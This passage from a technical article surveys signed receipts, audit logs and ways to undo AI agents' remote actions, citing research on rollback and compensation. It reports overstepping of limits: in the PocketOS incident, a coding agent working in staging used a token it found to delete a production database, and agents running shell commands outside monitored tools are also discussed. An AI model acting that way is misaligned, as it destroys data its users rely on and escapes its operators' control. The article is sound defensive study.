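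HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard, already lets either side sign selected parts of a message. The signature remains valid when a proxy decrypts and forwards the message, provided the proxy does not alter the signed parts. Kasselman and colleagues describe a version for AI agents and other automated programs in which the client must sign its requests but signed responses are optional. A log of signed requests would prove what the agent asked for but not what T answered, which would require signed responses.

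T has to sign the request's method and address along with its reply, which the standard allows. The reply to the deletion is a 204 with no content, so a signature on the reply alone would fit any successful deletion, and the company could present it as proof that T had deleted a different ticket. Kasselman and colleagues warn that one of the standard's address fields covers only the path and query. If T signs that field without the server's name, a receipt from a test system might pass for one from the real service.

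Some existing signatures, as with TLS, prove a message's origin only to the customer who receives it. For example, GitHub can notify a customer's server when something changes, and it signs these notifications with a secret that it shares with the customer.

Receipts created on the agent's side prove less about T. The receipts in Maxwell's Epistemic Guard come from a proxy that the agent's user runs. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) create receipts in the program that runs the agent. Each receipt ties a claim in the agent's answer to its source text, the version of that source and the sequence of recorded events. In tests, the researchers tried to pass off parts of one record as belonging to another, for example by attaching a claim to a different run. The check detected 1,275 of 1,280 such swaps.

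In the ticket example, this method could expose an agent that answered "ticket 4711 is deleted" and cited a reply from yesterday's run, but it could not expose a reply from T that was false. Hu and colleagues also assume that the program running the agent records events faithfully.

| Who signs | What the signature shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| T | T reported this outcome for this request | Whether the report is true, and whether the ticket is still deleted |
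| A proxy on the customer's side | The proxy recorded this exchange | Whether T's reply was true, and whether the proxy's owner invented the record |
| The program that runs the agent | The claim, its source and the recorded events belong together | Whether the program recorded the events correctly |

A signature on one record doesn't prove that no others are missing. Zhao cites an experiment from another 2026 preprint, *Hearsay*, in which researchers omitted or invented entries in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log, like the one in SNooPy, flagged none of the 28 cases, while a separate log outside the agent's software flagged all of them. A hash chain protects entries only after the software has written them, so it can't detect when the software writes a false entry or leaves one out.

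T could reduce this weakness by numbering the receipts for each account. A customer with receipts 1 to 46 and 48 would know that receipt 47 was missing. But if T never issued a number for an action, there would be no gap. T could also send regular signed summaries of its log to an outside organisation. It would then be hard for T to rewrite old entries or show different versions to different customers. Kuehlewind and Birkholz include a related device, "transparency receipts", in their architecture.

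Signed records are still uncommon even among tools built to trace AI agents. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works and found that few reported any protection against tampering. Signed receipts, like agent identifiers and idempotency keys, need T's cooperation, but they require far less of T than a provenance recorder would.

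## What does the missing record mean for undoing an agent's changes?

If the AI agent's session goes wrong, the employee's company will want to reverse whatever the agent changed, and for that it needs a list of the changes. A descendant query from the agent's process is the obvious way to get one. In the ticket example, it leads to four places:

| Where the search arrives | What it finds there |
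|---|---|
| `report.md` on A | The file, and anything that later read it |
| The connection to server B | B's records of what the request affected |
| The connection to the model provider | Extent unknown |
| The connection to the ticket service T | Extent unknown |

The model provider's connection belongs in the last group because the provider's servers can run tools themselves.

Let *L* be the objects that the agent's own processes changed according to the records of A and B, and let *C* be everything the session changed anywhere. If the records are accurate, *L* ⊆ *C*, so the query gives a lower bound. It gives no upper bound, since one request to T may change a single ticket or import ten thousand. (Further down the search, dependence explosion may make the same query overstate the effects on A.)

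"Extent unknown" means that the agent may have changed something or may only have read a page, and A's graph doesn't show which. An investigator can replace the mark with a finding once T's audit log or a readable copy of the requests shows what happened.

Recovery software can easily treat a tool call with unknown effects as if it had none. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for a second tool to reverse each tool call and, if it finds none, assumes that the call had no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because a command that prints text has no inverse and needs none, and raising an error for every such command would interrupt normal work. But an email tool has no inverse either, and its effects are permanent. They call the rule a simplifying assumption and leave alternatives to future work.

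*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime for AI agents, takes the opposite approach. It records each intended remote call before making it. If a crash leaves the call without a confirmed outcome, its status remains unknown. The runtime may request a receipt if the service supports this, but it must not treat the call as never having run or simply resend it. This leads to some unnecessary checks, but under the other rule, the company may close the incident while a wrong change is still in place at T.

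### Restoring host A's disk

Suppose the company restores A's disk at 11:00 from a snapshot taken at 10:40, before the agent started work. `report.md` disappears, along with the agent's saved conversation and the application's log of its tool calls. If the recorder kept its graph on the same disk, the session's graph disappears too, so the company should copy it elsewhere before the restore. The restore changes nothing at T. The customer still has the email, and the billing system still has its notice.

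Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, model this mismatch. Write *S*(*t*) for the agent's state at time *t* and *W*(*t*) for the state of the outside world. Restoring a checkpoint from time *t*₀ at a later time *t*₁ produces the combination

(*S*(*t*₀), *W*(*t*₁)),

which may never have existed during the original run. Wu and colleagues identify two consequences. An *orphaned effect* is an outside change that the agent can no longer track because it has lost the identifier. An *effect replay* happens when the agent repeats an action that it has no record of performing.

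Both could happen if A had crashed between the update and the deletion. Ticket 4711 would still be open at T, but the restored agent would not have its number. It would read `tickets.csv`, find the same complaint and create ticket 4712. If the crash came after the deletion, the agent might repeat all three requests, and the customer might get a second email.

Wu and colleagues found failures of this kind in only 40 of 1,735 benchmark runs (2.3%), mainly because few of the tasks had lasting effects on outside services. They then built 96 workflows that did, involving payments, messages and changes to remote resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the agent's record of it. Recovery failed in 90 cases when the workflow acted before recording, and in 93 when it recorded first, because the agent could then skip an action that had never taken place. Changing the order therefore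 does not solve the problem. These rates come from interruptions at the worst moment, so they don't predict how often agents fail in practice.

An idempotency key should let T recognise a repeated request, but only if the restored agent sends the same key. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a coding agent and a simulated bank that detected duplicates by a reference number. The model generated this number itself and generated a new one after each restore. All 10 runs with a restore made a duplicate transfer, while none of the 10 runs without one did. A safer application would compute the key from fixed details, such as the complaint's number and the intended action, or store it where the restore won't overwrite it.

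ACRFence, a proposal for the second option, would log irreversible calls outside the agent and, after a restore, have a language model compare each new call with the log. If a new call meant the same thing as a logged one, ACRFence would return the old reply to the agent. If it differed in substance, for example in the recipient, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly started a separate branch. Zheng and colleagues have run tests of the problem but have not yet tested ACRFence.

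### What a remote reversal needs

To reverse the agent's change to the ticket's priority, the company needs five things:

| Requirement | For ticket 4711 | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| The resource's identifier | The number 4711 | The text of the requests, or the application's log |
| Its earlier state | The old priority | A read request before the update |
| An operation that restores or compensates | Another update, with the old priority | T's API |
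| Permission | A token that allows updates | An account at T |
| No later changes | The version that the agent's update produced | T, at the time of the reversal |

A kernel recorder provides none of these when a running process sends encrypted requests. A company that suspects its agent will also probably cancel the agent's token before reversing its changes, which can remove the permission needed to reverse them.

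The earlier state is the hardest information to recover afterwards, because T's reply to an update contains the new priority but may not include the old one. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore divides every tool into three parts. A "prepare" step saves whatever the reversal will need, an "exec" step then makes the change, and a "reverse" script can undo it. For a command that deletes a database, the prepare step saves a copy of the database's structure and rows. For a ticket deletion, it would fetch the complete ticket before the exec step sends the DELETE request.

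*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) shows why the last requirement matters. In its test, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it later, and recovery software then tried to remove the agent's edit. Restoring the old file erased the other person's work in all four cases, even when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the software restored the file only if nobody had changed it after the agent, the later work survived in all four cases, but the agent's edit also remained. Merging the file versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In a similar database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that another user had added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the original state would have passed.

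In these small local tests, the edits happened one after another. On a live service, someone could change the ticket between the company's check and its update. HTTP can combine the two steps. The client sends the expected version in an `If-Match` header, and a server that supports the header rejects the update if the current version is different.

Services could supply more of the requirements themselves. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that each API reply include an "undo context" with the information needed to start a reversal and any time limit. If T's action depended on the billing company, T would return the earlier of the two companies' deadlines. This is a design for future APIs, and both companies would have to implement it.

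### Which effects can the company reverse?

An action is *reversible* if the company can restore the exact earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action as *compensable* if it has no exact inverse but a further action can leave the world in an acceptable state. In this section, all other actions are *final*.

| Effect | Possible remedy | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the ticket | Delete it | Compensable, because T has used the number and may have notified people |
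| Updating the priority | Write back the old value | Reversible, if the old value is known and nobody has acted on the new one |
| Deleting the ticket | Restore it, or create a copy | Reversible if T only hid it, compensable if T erased it but a copy exists, otherwise final |
| Emailing the customer | Send a correction | Final |

The three requests also have to be considered together. Ticket 4711 did not exist before the session and does not exist after it, so reversing the session requires no further change to the ticket. Comparing T's open tickets before and after would show no difference. Only the email and the billing notice remain, and the agent requested neither directly.

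Waghmare and Sufi's classification could miss that email. They treat a message the agent deliberately sends to an outsider as irreversible, even if someone can delete the stored copy. But when a change to a record triggers a notification, they classify the action by whether the record can be recovered. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer rules.

The paper's draft registry assigns classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. It labels 203 of them as changing something, and 115 of those (57%) as irreversible. The labels are uncertain. One of the paper's two authors reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools. These ratings matched the registry for 75 tools and were more severe for 67. The registry may therefore be too optimistic, although the reviewer mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested.

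### Recording calls in order to reverse them

In 1987, database researchers proposed *sagas*, which split a long transaction into steps and pair each step with a compensating operation that undoes it. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models that call web APIs. It looks up the reverse of each call in a table and, if there is no entry, has the model write one. It then records whether the reversal worked, so that a bad suggestion should fail only once. For actions that have no inverse, GoEX limits the possible damage by restricting which credentials the model can use. The paper describes the design but reports no measurements.

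RAC adds a persistent log of tool calls. When a call fails, RAC first retries it and then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes through the log in reverse order and runs a compensating tool for each completed call, using details from the original reply, such as the booking number. A developer can specify which tool compensates for which, or a language model can guess.

In the most relevant test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the correct response was to cancel the first two. RAC did so in two of three runs, and an earlier system, SagaLLM, in one of three. Ordinary agents failed every time, even when instructed to recover from errors. With a stronger reasoning model, every system, including RAC, failed all three runs. Three runs per system are too few to rank them, but the results give no reason to rely on automatic compensation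 alone.

Other systems avoid the need to reverse an action by delaying it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds outgoing actions in an "outbox" until the software has checked the whole task. In 45 workflows designed to break a policy, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. Its median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, but rollback covers only local state. After releasing an action, Cordon can only help someone audit it or compensate for it.

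Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine the two approaches. Atomix runs reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. It holds irreversible ones, such as emails, until the task succeeds. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on tasks that ended in failure or cancellation, so that the email should never have gone out:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
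|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

Two other methods also avoided sending any emails by holding them back, but they needed more code for each tool. Atomix's advantage in general recovery is less clear. With many injected faults, 17 of 30 tasks finished cleanly under Atomix and 16 of 30 under checkpoint recovery.

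Delaying requests would help only partly in the ticket example. The software could hold back the deletion, but it can't hold back the create request for long, because the agent needs the ticket's number before it can send the update. If creating the ticket triggers the email, no outbox on A can stop it, because T sends the email itself.

All of these systems also miss anything the agent does outside the tools they control, such as running `curl` in a shell with a token it found.

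### The PocketOS deletion

An AI agent did roughly this in April 2026. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the deletion to April 24. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records, and kept its production database at the hosting company Railway. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy for testing.

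Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a Railway API token on the user's machine and used it to call `volumeDelete`, which deletes a storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's web dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours, but the API carried them out immediately, with no way to undo them. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, wrote that a single call had deleted the database and all its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

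Railway at first indicated that it could recover neither the database nor the backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS got all of it back, and explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab implies that Railway used these for the recovery, and Particle News' *PocketOS data restored after AI agent wipe*, a news aggregator's summary, states this directly. It also reports that before the recovery, PocketOS staff had been rebuilding records from payment receipts and email logs.

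A host recorder could have captured the operation's name and the volume's identifier, because the command Railway published is a `curl` call with both in its arguments. That would have helped establish what happened, but the graph would have contained none of the database's contents. The earlier state existed in Railway's backups, but the API had no operation to restore it, so Railway had to carry out the recovery itself.

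Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it now also delays deleting the backups. The same `curl` command can therefore be undone for two days, although a recorder on the customer's machine could produce the same graph as before.
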